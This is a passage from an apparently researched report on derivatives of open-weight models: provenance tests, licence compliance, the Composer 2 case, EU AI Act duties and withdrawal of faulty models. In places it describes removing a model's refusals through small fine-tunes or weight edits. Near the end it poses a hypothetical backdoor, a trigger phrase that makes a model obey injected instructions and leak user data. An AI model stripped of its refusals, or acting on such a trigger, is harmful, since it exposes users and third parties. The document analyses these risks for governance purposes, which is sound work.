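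- **Heavy retraining.** The further *C* moves from *P*, the less the two have in common. A strict threshold would miss such a child, and a loose one would let in strangers.

The method also needs *P*'s starting values, which developers seldom publish, and the suspect's weights, which the authority might have to get through a court.

The threshold determines how often the test misses a model that does descend from the parent and how often it wrongly matches an unrelated one. An error rate that is tolerable in one dispute could be useless for filling in a hub's missing labels. If a test wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs, checking one file against 1,000 possible parents would produce about ten false matches.

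### Inferring descent from behaviour

When a company keeps its weights private, outsiders can only send prompts and study the answers. *Stemma* (2026) reduces each answer to one of a fixed set of choices, so differences in wording don't matter, and tests whether a suspected derivative makes the same choices as the source model in the same regions of input. Derived models often inherit these patterns, which independently trained models are less likely to reproduce.

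*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the training data to test whether a suspect model descends from a developer's own. Developers shuffle their data before training, and models tend to remember later examples better than earlier ones. A developer can therefore check whether the suspect model better remembers the examples that came later in the developer's training run. An unrelated model should show such a pattern only by chance, and the developer can calculate how likely that is. If the developer makes an accusation only when that probability is below one in a million, an unrelated model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrongly accused.

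The test limits false accusations much more firmly than a similarity threshold chosen by experiment. It doesn't limit missed descendants in the same way, because further training weakens a model's memory of earlier examples. A company that retrained a model heavily could unintentionally erase much of the evidence. Only someone with a record of the original training order, usually the developer, can run the test.

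### What licences ask of a derivative

A licence attaches conditions to using a model or passing it on. The conditions vary even among models that people loosely call open.

| Terms | Main condition | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, as for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Keep the copyright notice and licence text | When someone passes on a copy |
| Apache 2.0 | Do the same, and mark any files changed | When someone passes on a copy or derivative |
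| Google's Gemma terms, as quoted in 2025 | Give recipients the agreement, including its limits on use | When someone passes on the model or a derivative |
| Moonshot AI's modified MIT, for Kimi K2.5 | Display the model's name prominently | When a large commercial product uses the model or a derivative |
| Kimi K3 licence | Sign a separate agreement with Moonshot | When a large hosting business uses the model or a derivative commercially |

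MIT and Apache 2.0 are permissive licences, which allow almost any use. A quantiser who republishes an Apache model should include the licence text, keep the notices and note in each changed file that it was changed. Gemma's terms also require a fine-tuner to pass on restrictions, such as a ban on sexual chatbots, to everyone who receives the fine-tune.

Moonshot's naming clause applies to products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. It first appeared with Kimi K2 in July 2025, when Maffulli (2025) raised it in *A new kind of badgeware license?* on the Open Source Initiative's licensing list. ("Badgeware" is software whose licence requires users to display its maker's name or logo.) The Kimi K3 licence, quoted by Willison (2026), requires an agreement from any hosting business that, together with its affiliates, has revenue above $20 million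 over twelve months. This appears to count all of a group's revenue, so a large company with a small hosting service would need an agreement too. The clause covers derivative works, so serving a quantised build of K3 wouldn't avoid it.

### How often the terms disappear

Even the modest conditions of permissive licences often go unmet. Jewitt and colleagues examined 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD (a similar licence). Only 4.2% included the full licence text, and only 3.2% included both the text and a copyright notice. Fifteen prominent organisations did no better, with seven complete cases among 462 of their models and datasets.

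When a model had both, applications built on it kept the notice in 121 of 2,104 cases (5.75%). The researchers argue that reuse without the required notices may fall outside the licence. A developer who never supplied a notice would probably struggle to complain that others left it out, but a business that wants certainty has little to rely on except a label.

Restrictions on use are also often lost. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model on Hugging Face and then to an application on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Licences written for machine learning, most of which limit what people may do with a model, were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. In 77.9% of those steps, the application had a permissive licence instead. For StarCoder, a code-writing model, 314 of the 321 applications with a known licence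 had dropped its terms.

The researchers compared licence labels, so the 4.2% does not measure licence violations. An application on GitHub often contains only code that downloads the model when someone runs it, and its author may correctly put an MIT licence on that code while the model keeps its own terms. The loss still matters, because people who read only the application's licence will not learn that the model has restrictions.

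The study's other main result is that permissive terms survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of chains, while every category of licence with stricter obligations survived in less than 7%. Developers who put MIT on everything out of habit would produce a similar pattern, so the gap doesn't show that developers take more trouble over permissive licences.

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and broader audit, found that 35.5% of steps from model to application removed restrictive clauses by switching to permissive terms. This figure is hard to compare with the 4.2% because it seems to be a share of all steps, including those from models that had no restrictive clauses.

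A model's licence also doesn't always reflect the terms of its training data. The heavily downloaded search model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is labelled Apache 2.0, but of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no declared licence and three require derivatives to keep the same terms. Courts haven't settled how far a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it. Most users couldn't check for such conflicts anyway, because only 7.1% of models on the hub declare their training data.

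### Does an adapter fall under its base model's licence?

Suppose someone trains a LoRA adapter on a Gemma model, publishes only the adapter, and labels it as MIT-licensed. The file contains the matrices *A* and *B* but none of Google's weights, so one could argue that the publisher has copied nothing and can ignore Google's terms. The counterargument is that its maker had to run Gemma thousands of times to train the adapter, which does nothing without Gemma.

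Whether publishing an adapter creates a duty towards the base model's developer depends mostly on the licence's wording. The MIT licence requires its notice in copies or substantial portions of the software, and an adapter contains neither. Apache 2.0 excludes from its definition of derivative works those that "remain separable from" the original, which fits an adapter fairly well. Publishing an adapter for a base under either licence therefore probably creates no such duty, although the publisher still needs to name the base so that others can use the file.

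Gemma's terms are broader, covering modifications of the model and works based on it. The fine-tuner also accepted those terms to get the model, so Google could rely on that agreement even if copyright law didn't treat the adapter as a derivative. The safer reading is that the adapter's publisher must pass on the terms, and that labelling the adapter only as MIT is wrong. How a court would rule is uncertain, partly because it is unsettled whether, and how far, copyright protects model weights.

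The user's position is clearer, because running the adapter requires Gemma, which comes with its own terms whatever the label on the adapter. If the publisher instead merges the adapter into the base model and uploads the result, the file contains a modified copy of Google's weights, and the publisher can no longer argue that nothing was copied.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

On 19 March 2026 Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2. The launch post presented it as a new Cursor model and did not say which model it was built on, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Within hours, a developer called Fynn inspected the tool's network traffic and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl", according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Cursor then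 confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and its co-founder Aman Sanger said it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi ...".

The identifier was only a label, and Cursor could have changed it. Without it, outsiders would have had to rely on tests of behaviour, which might not identify the base of a model as heavily retrained as Composer 2. Cursor's Lee Robinson said the base accounted for about a quarter of the total computing and Cursor's own training for the rest. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base and describes further training on a large body of mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning that updated all the weights. Composer 2 is still a derivative because Cursor started with Moonshot's weights.

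Cursor's obligations to Moonshot depend on which agreement it was using. Under the public licence, the ordinary MIT condition would hardly matter, since Cursor sells access to the model and doesn't distribute copies. The naming clause applies to use, so it applies even if Cursor keeps the weights private. The newsletter Natural 20 put Cursor's reported revenue at $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, more than eight times the threshold. If only the public licence applied, Cursor should have displayed "Kimi K2.5" prominently in its product, and a mention in a blog post or technical report wouldn't have been enough.

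But Moonshot described the arrangement as an "authorized commercial partnership" through the hosting company Fireworks AI, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. The terms of the partnership aren't public, and they could have either kept or replaced the naming clause. So the reports show that Cursor left out the base model's name, but not that it broke a licence. VentureBeat describes the use as commercially licensed while suggesting that Cursor may not have met the attribution requirement. Moonshot, which would have been the party to complain, congratulated Cursor on the launch.

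The licence gave Cursor's customers no right to know the base model, whatever Moonshot had agreed. They still had reasons to care. Some buyers have rules about where their software comes from, and customers can't look up a developer's published tests without knowing who the developer is. Cursor's own position also changed after the lineage became public. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) describes a November 2026 congressional report which disclosed that the company, by then owned by SpaceX, had told two House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

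## Who is legally responsible for a modified model

A licence sets out a modifier's duties to the model's developer. Regulation adds duties to authorities, customers and the public, and lawmakers have to decide who in the chain is responsible for them. The European Union now has detailed rules for modified models under its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, though much of the detail is in later guidance.

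### Provider, modifier and deployer

The Act has separate rules for models and for systems. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot, that contains one or more models. The model rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products.

The provider of such a model is whoever develops it, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) treat an upload to a public hub as placing a model on the market. The provider is the developer who uploads the model, not the hub. The definition covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include giving a model away. A hobbyist with no business interest may therefore fall outside it.

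Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who runs a chatbot at home for fun is not a deployer.

The Act doesn't define "modifier", but the Commission uses "downstream modifier" for anyone who changes a general-purpose model without being its original provider or acting on that provider's behalf. Under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, a modifier has either a provider's duties or none, depending on how much they changed the model.

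Suppose the tutoring company bases its app on a volunteer's 4-bit build of Qwen3.8-27B. Alibaba is the provider of the model, and the volunteer is a modifier. The company is the provider of the app, which is an AI system, and a school that uses the app with its pupils is a deployer.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If a model has systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Systemic risks are specific to the most advanced models and could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model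 has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The Act doesn't specify which changes make a modifier responsible for these duties, as the law firm behind Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. In its guidelines, the European Commission answers that a modifier becomes a provider only by making a "significant change" to how general or capable the model is, or to the systemic risk it poses. As an indication of when this happens, it compares the training compute of the modification with that of the original model:

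*C*(modification) > ⅓ · *C*(original)

Some developers don't publish their training compute. If the modifier doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk (a third of 10²⁵) and about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model (a third of 10²³, the threshold the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models).

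A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification. The copyright policy and the summary of training content also cover only the data the modifier added. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes this as supplementing the original provider's documentation. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the additional duties for such models.

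The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a company that ignores them takes a considerable risk.

### A worked example

For many language models, the guidelines allow a simple estimate of training compute:

*C* ≈ 6 · *P* · *D*

*P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. Full training has three rounds of multiplication, and each multiplication comes with an addition, which gives the 6.

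Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is enough for the Commission to treat it as a general-purpose model, but the presumption of systemic risk requires about 14 times as much. Someone who modified the model using a third of its training compute, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, would become the provider of the modified model.

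Fine-tuning this model on 50 million tokens uses at most 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁷) = 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, one hundred-thousandth of the threshold. LoRA would use even less.

Full fine-tuning involves the same number of weights as the original training, so the test depends only on the number of training tokens. The modifier would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original 15 trillion. At Tinker's price for a model of this size, training on 50 million tokens would cost $22 and training on 5 trillion would cost $2.2 million.

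If nobody outside the developer could estimate the original compute, a stricter fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP would apply, which further training of this model would reach after about 700 billion tokens. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore cause others who modify its model to become providers at a lower amount of compute.

Cursor's Composer 2 probably crossed the Commission's threshold. Cursor's Lee Robinson said the Kimi K2.5 base accounted for about a quarter of the total computing, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much as the base, or nine times the threshold. Cursor may have counted some computing that the Commission excludes, but the excluded computing would have to be most of the total to change the result. On these figures, Cursor is the provider of Composer 2 if it offers the model in the EU.

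Composer 2 might also legally count as a model with systemic risk. When someone builds on existing weights, the guidelines count the compute used to train those weights towards the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. If training Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total for Composer 2 would exceed the threshold.

### Quantised, distilled and merged versions

The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle. It cites quantisation, distillation and merging as techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Alibaba's own quantised build of a Qwen model would therefore legally be the same model, and Alibaba would have to update its documentation to cover the build.

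A third party's build comes under the rules for modifiers instead. The guidelines have no special rule for these builds, but the compute test almost always excludes them, because quantising a model usually involves little or no training. So a volunteer who publishes a 4-bit build has no duties as a model provider, unless the Commission decides on other grounds that the build changed the model significantly. It isn't clear whether a loss of capability, as in a poor 2-bit build, could count as a significant change.

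Distillation trains new weights, so a distilled model is better understood as a new model than as a modified one. Its maker is its provider if the model meets the usual criteria for a general-purpose model. Under the guidelines, the compute counted towards the 10²⁵ threshold includes the compute used to generate private training examples, but not the compute that trained the larger model. If the larger model wrote 100 answers and the maker kept the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

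Under the guidelines, a merged model's compute is the sum of the compute behind all the combined weights. Merging two models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model above the threshold for systemic risk, even if the merging took a few minutes on a laptop. But models that merge well usually share a base, so most of their compute comes from the same training run. The guidelines don't specify whether to count that run once or twice, though counting it once makes more sense.

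### The case for counting compute

The Commission's reasoning for the one-third test amounts to roughly the following argument:

1. A modifier should take on a provider's duties only after changing the model significantly.
2. Significant changes generally take a lot of training compute.
3. The same change takes more compute on a larger model, so the line should be relative to the original.
4. A modifier can estimate compute much more easily than it can measure changes in capability or risk.
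5. By the time a modification has used a third of the original compute, the change is likely to be significant, and the original provider can't reasonably foresee its effect on systemic risk.

It is reasonable to set the threshold relative to the original model's training compute. Fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would treat people who modify large models more harshly. Compute is also fairly easy to estimate before training starts, and the Commission accepts an error of 30%. The choice of one third has less support, because the guidelines present it as an expectation and offer no experiment to justify it over a tenth or a half.

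The main objection to the Commission's compute threshold is that a modification can change a model significantly while using little compute. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a 2023 study of techniques for improving finished models, including fine-tuning, better prompts and access to tools. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, far below the Commission's threshold. However, the gains were on particular benchmarks and don't show that a model improved at everything.

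Compute is an even worse guide to how much a modification changes a model's refusals. Training on as few as 1,600 harmless examples made an 8-billion-weight Llama comply with at least a third of harmful requests. If each example had 1,000 tokens, one pass over them would use about three million times less compute than the threshold for the model in the worked example. Some tools remove refusals by editing the weights directly, without any training.

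### Replies to the objection

The European Commission could treat a modification that used little compute as creating a new provider, but this seems unlikely in practice. Defenders of the test can point out that it is only indicative, and that the legal question is whether the change was significant. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original compute. A business that relied on this advice could reasonably complain if the Commission applied a different standard.

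The test is also easy to apply and saves small developers money. A person who spends $22 on fine-tuning would otherwise have to pay for evaluations or legal advice costing far more than the model. The Commission couldn't examine every modified model, since Qwen alone has well over a hundred thousand derivatives.

Lowering the threshold at which a fine-tuner becomes a provider would also achieve less than the objection suggests. If the 8-billion-weight model has no systemic risk, even its original developer has no duty under the model rules to test its refusals. Making every fine-tuner of such a model a provider would produce more documentation and copyright policies but no safety tests. The objection is more serious for models with systemic risk, because their providers must evaluate them.

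For those models, the Commission's reasoning suggests that the original developer is responsible. If a provider can't be expected to foresee the effects of very large modifications, that suggests it should foresee the effects of ordinary ones. Removing refusals is one of the most foreseeable modifications to an open-weight model. A developer that releases such a model should therefore assess how dangerous it would be without its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is an inference from the guidelines, and the Commission might not enforce it.

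Other rules, including the AI Act's bans and its requirements for high-risk systems, cover some harmful uses but leave gaps.

### The open-source exemption

The Act exempts some providers of open models from three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. The rationale is that publishing a model already makes it fairly transparent. But open weights don't show what the training data contained, so these providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

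The exemption has four main conditions:

- The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model.
- The provider must not charge for any of these, directly or indirectly.
- The weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model must be public.
- The model must not have systemic risk.

According to the European Commission, a licence fails if it allows only research or requires an additional licence above a certain number of users. Kimi K3's licence would probably fail, because it requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement. A licence may require attribution and include proportionate safety restrictions. A provider may sell optional support but can't make a paid hosting service the only way to get the model.

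A derivative doesn't inherit the exemption from its base model. A modifier below the one-third threshold isn't a provider, so it doesn't need the exemption. A modifier above the threshold qualifies only if its own release meets the conditions. If it publishes the new weights free of charge under an open licence, its duties cover only copyright and training content, and only for the data it added. If it keeps the weights private, as Cursor did, it has the full set of duties even though it started from an open model.

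The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so someone who retrained a very large open model heavily enough to become its provider couldn't avoid the duties by giving the result away.

### Amendments and enforcement

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is the first major amendment to the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. Pearce, a lawyer at K&L Gates, reports that it delayed the rules for high-risk systems but left those for general-purpose AI models on schedule. The one-third test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) appears unchanged, since the official download page lists no version later than July 2025.

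Model providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

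The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents providers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The office now expects providers to have checked whether their models are general-purpose or have systemic risk, and to have their documents ready. It has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models. The tutoring company could use it to complain about the original developer, but a complaint about the volunteer's 4-bit build would have little basis in the model rules.

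### Putting a modified model into a high-risk system

The Act classes some systems as high-risk because of what people use them for, and its list includes systems that evaluate what students have learned. The provider of a high-risk system has much heavier duties than the provider of an ordinary chatbot. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, an official copy of the amended text, another party can take over those duties in three ways:

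- by putting its own name on an existing high-risk system
- by substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- by changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

None of these depends on training compute. Suppose a chain of schools starts using the tutoring app, which only explains homework, to mark exams. The chain becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it changed only the app's instructions. Spending $2 million to retrain the model for a harmless purpose would not make someone the provider of a high-risk system.

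The tutoring company would then no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to help the schools comply. The Omnibus specified that this help includes, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. A company can avoid this duty by stating clearly beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

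It is harder to tell when a change to the model inside a high-risk system counts as a substantial modification. Replacing the 16-bit original with a 4-bit build might count, particularly if the provider had not planned for it and the system made more mistakes afterwards. In June 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this question and on how to divide responsibility along the chain.

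The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its model, covering the information and technical help it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. If the tutoring company moved into exam marking, it would apparently need an agreement with Alibaba and perhaps with the volunteer who made the quantised build. Neither has an obvious reason to sign one with a company that downloaded the model for free. The practical solution may be for the company to buy the model from a hosting service that offers such terms, or to make the quantised build itself.

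These duties don't apply yet. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for certain high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

### Bans on systems that make abusive images

The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026) dates both bans from 2 December 2026. They apply regardless of how much compute anyone used.

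According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), nobody may place a system on the market if its intended purpose is to make this material. The ban also covers systems that lack adequate safeguards and foreseeably produce it "without requiring significant technical modification". Deployers may not use any system to make it.

An adapter made to undress real people in photographs is a hard case. An app that combines the adapter with an image model is clearly a banned system. The adapter alone can't produce anything, so a person who only uploads it could argue that it isn't a system. The image model's developer could argue that its release is legal because the abuse requires a modification. That argument is persuasive if users have to train the adapter themselves, but less so if they can add a ready-made one in two clicks.

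Lawmakers made some allowance for open releases. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the reasoning attached to the law, lists refusal training, filters and cleaned training data among the possible safeguards. When people get round a safeguard, the provider must take corrective steps that are reasonable for the way it released the system. A company that hosts its model on a website can block the workaround for everyone, while a publisher of downloadable weights can only release a new version.

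Before the law passed, the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch welcomed the ban on non-consensual images but warned that it must not cover legitimate uses (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026, *Addition to the AI Act*). The final text accordingly has exceptions for consent and for edits that don't expose more of a person's body. The ban on use also doesn't cover someone who makes such images privately at home, because the Act doesn't count that person as a deployer. Any case against them would have to rest on other laws, such as national criminal law.

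### Other ways to assign responsibility

Lawmakers elsewhere have used different tests, and the EU has a separate law on compensation. The table describes four texts as they stood on the dates given.

| Law or bill | Whom it covers | How it treats changes to a model |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | It adds the developer's later fine-tuning to the original training. |
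| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that cost more than $100 million in compute | It also covers models distilled from these if the compute cost more than $5 million. |
| EU Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024 | Manufacturers of defective products, including software | Whoever substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become its manufacturer. |
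| UK Crime and Policing Bill, as proposed in 2025 | People who possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse images | It applies whatever the size or origin of the model. |

SB 53 counts fine-tuning toward its training-compute threshold so that a developer can't stay below it by splitting training into stages. It also requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a substantially modified version of a covered model. The law appears to cover only developers who have themselves used, or intend to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. If so, someone who uses little compute to fine-tune another company's very large model would have no duties under it. Training the 8-billion-weight model in the worked example took about 1/140 of the threshold compute.

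The distillation rule in New York's RAISE Act went further than the EU guidelines, which do not count the compute used to train the larger model. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, so the rule may have been changed or dropped.

Product liability lets injured people claim compensation for damage from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. The EU directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Where safety law sets no other standard, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. A fine-tune that used little compute but removed a model's refusals could meet this test. Staying below the one-third compute threshold would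 not protect the fine-tuner, because the Commission's guidelines cover only the AI Act and expressly exclude liability law.

The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably covers the volunteer's build. The exclusion doesn't protect the tutoring company, which sells a product containing the build. If a defect in the app injured a pupil, the company could be liable even if the volunteer's rounding caused the defect. Companies can share such costs by contract, as Orrick suggests for the AI Act's duties, but someone who downloads a free file usually has nobody to negotiate with.

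Williams and colleagues describe the UK proposal as an offence aimed at models that someone has optimised to create child sexual abuse material. The government proposed a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A small adapter made for this purpose would be illegal to possess even if its owner had never generated an image with it. The developer of the base model would not be guilty merely because a stranger had adapted it.

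An offence based on what someone made a model to do avoids the main weakness of the compute test. It suits material that has almost no legitimate use, but would work much less well for general "uncensored" models, which security researchers and novelists also use. It needs an exception for people who test whether models can produce such material. Prosecutors must also find the model file, which may be on a private disk.

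### Should the law regulate modifiers directly?

Williams and colleagues, writing mainly about the EU and the UK, set out three approaches. Governments could place duties on the people who modify models, require the original developers to reduce the risks of modification, or pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and clearer liability law.

The law could require modifiers to test for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. The argument for these duties is that only the modifier knows what it changed, and no developer can predict every fine-tune. A person who fine-tunes an open-weight model also has the weights, so they can test and repair the result more easily than someone who fine-tunes through an API.

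Williams and colleagues also raise several objections. Modifiers range from students to multinational companies, so no single set of duties would suit them all. Many know little about how the original developer trained the model. Compliance costs would fall hardest on the smallest modifiers and might discourage useful work, such as adapting a model for medicine. Williams and colleagues also found that verified examples of damage caused by modified models were "surprisingly scarce" in 2025, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification was responsible.

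Rules are easier to enforce against the original developers because there are few of them and most have money. Such rules could require stronger safeguards or limits on what customers may change. These limits work well through an API, where the developer can inspect a customer's training data and refuse a job, but they do little once the weights are public. The developer of an open-weight model can only act before release, by filtering its training data, testing the worst case or deciding not to release the weights. Strict rules could therefore push developers towards closed models, which would prevent most modification, both harmful and harmless.

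Voluntary guidance costs little and might improve the habits of careful publishers. It wouldn't affect people who remove safeguards on purpose.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and including modification risks in any rules for original developers. They also recommend that governments monitor modifiers and add targeted duties if some modifiers could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) has since proposed a narrower duty to renew a model's safety document after fine-tuning.

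A targeted duty would need a better trigger than compute. It could apply to businesses that publish fine-tunes or merges, since these can change a model's refusals a great deal. It could require those businesses to name the base model and report the results of a paired refusal test. The burden on a company would be light because the test costs little to run on small models, and the exception for non-commercial work would spare students and hobbyists.

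The reporting duty would also miss many of the people who cause the most concern. Someone who publishes uncensored models under a pseudonym from outside the EU has little reason to file a report, and a regulator may never learn who they are. The duty would mainly improve information about ordinary derivatives, whose makers may have weakened the model's refusals without noticing. That could still help a business choosing between two builds. Regulators would have to reach the others through the hubs and hosting services that distribute and run their models.

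## Who can still monitor, restrict or withdraw a model

A regulator that wants to stop a harmful derivative usually needs a company to act, and different companies can reach different copies. The table shows the situation once an open-weight model has been public for a while.

| Party | What it can see | What it can refuse | What it can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Use of its own API, downloads of its own files, public complaints | API customers, and everyone before release | It can replace the model on its API and publish new weights. |
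| Hub | Uploaded files, accounts and download requests, plus activity in any demos it runs | Uploads, accounts and places in its search results | It can remove files from its own site. |
| Application maker | What users type, if the application sends it to the maker's servers | Its own users, and models it prefers not to offer | It can change an online application at once, but a desktop one only when users update. |
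| Hosting service | Customers' prompts and the model's answers | Customers and individual requests | It can change or remove the model for all its customers. |
| Payment company | What a business sells and who pays for it | Service to the business | It can't remove anything itself, but it can make removal a condition of service. |
| State | Whatever the law lets it demand | Sale or use on its territory | It can order the others to act. |

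Developers can still influence businesses that operate in public. Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image models, prohibited sexually explicit uses from 31 July 2025. The image hub Civitai announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that its online generator would drop Stability's core models from 30 July. Anyone with Stable Diffusion on a home computer could keep using it as before.

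Hugging Face prohibits models designed for breaking into computer systems, but it has enforced the rule unevenly. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the hub had more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated". In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, that the uploader had advertised for offensive cyberattacks. Other models from the same uploader stayed up, including another GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, and the company did not explain why. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes a similar inconsistency, with the hub removing models that imitated the Chinese president singing but keeping similar models of Joe Biden.

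A hub can see much more when it also runs models. Hugging Face's Spaces are web pages where anyone can try a model, usually for free. Whoever builds a Space is an application maker and could check its inputs and outputs. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, used an AI model to read the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% of these Spaces checked their output, and none checked the prompts or uploaded pictures. Application makers also depend on whoever distributes their product. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a report that Apple threatened to remove the chatbot Grok from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes.

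A hosting service can stop a use for all its customers at once, but they may find another host. 404 Media reported that Civitai and its hosting supplier, OctoML, restricted sexual image generation after a press investigation. An update to the announcement soon mentioned a possible new supplier and suggested that such images might return the next day.

Payment companies can't see prompts or weights, but few businesses can operate without their services. Fortune (2026) reports that one of them, Stripe, bought OpenRouter, which routes requests to model hosts, for more than $7 billion. Stripe could therefore refuse an AI company's payments, its traffic or both.

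States have the widest formal powers. The European Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market. The US government used a nominally voluntary review to delay new models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. Such a review can only delay models that haven't been released, and an order to withdraw an open-weight model doesn't retrieve the copies people already have.

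### A fault found after release

Suppose Alibaba discovers a serious security fault in Qwen3.8-27B. When a document contains a certain phrase, the model follows any instructions that come after it, including instructions to send the user's data to a stranger. Thousands of derivatives of the model already exist when Alibaba finds the fault. Alibaba trains a corrected version, publishes it and deletes the faulty files.

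| Copy | When the correction reaches it | What deleting the old files does |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's own API | At once | Nothing more is needed |
| A server that fetches the latest version whenever it starts | At the next restart | It can no longer fetch the faulty version |
| A hosting service's copy | When the host installs it | Nothing |
| A separate adapter | When its user updates the base model | New users can't get the old base from Alibaba |
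| A quantised build | When someone makes a new build and users download it | Nothing |
| A fine-tune or merge | When its maker rebuilds or patches it | Nothing |
| A file on a disconnected computer | When its owner hears about the fault and replaces the file | Nothing |

When the fault is in the base model, separate adapters are the easiest derivatives to correct, because the user can replace the base alone. Someone still needs to test the adapter with the new base.

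A full fine-tune has the fault mixed into its own weights. If its maker still has the training data, they can repeat the training on the corrected base. Otherwise they could try adding Alibaba's correction directly:

*W*(patched) = *W*(fine-tune) + *W*(corrected) − *W*(faulty)

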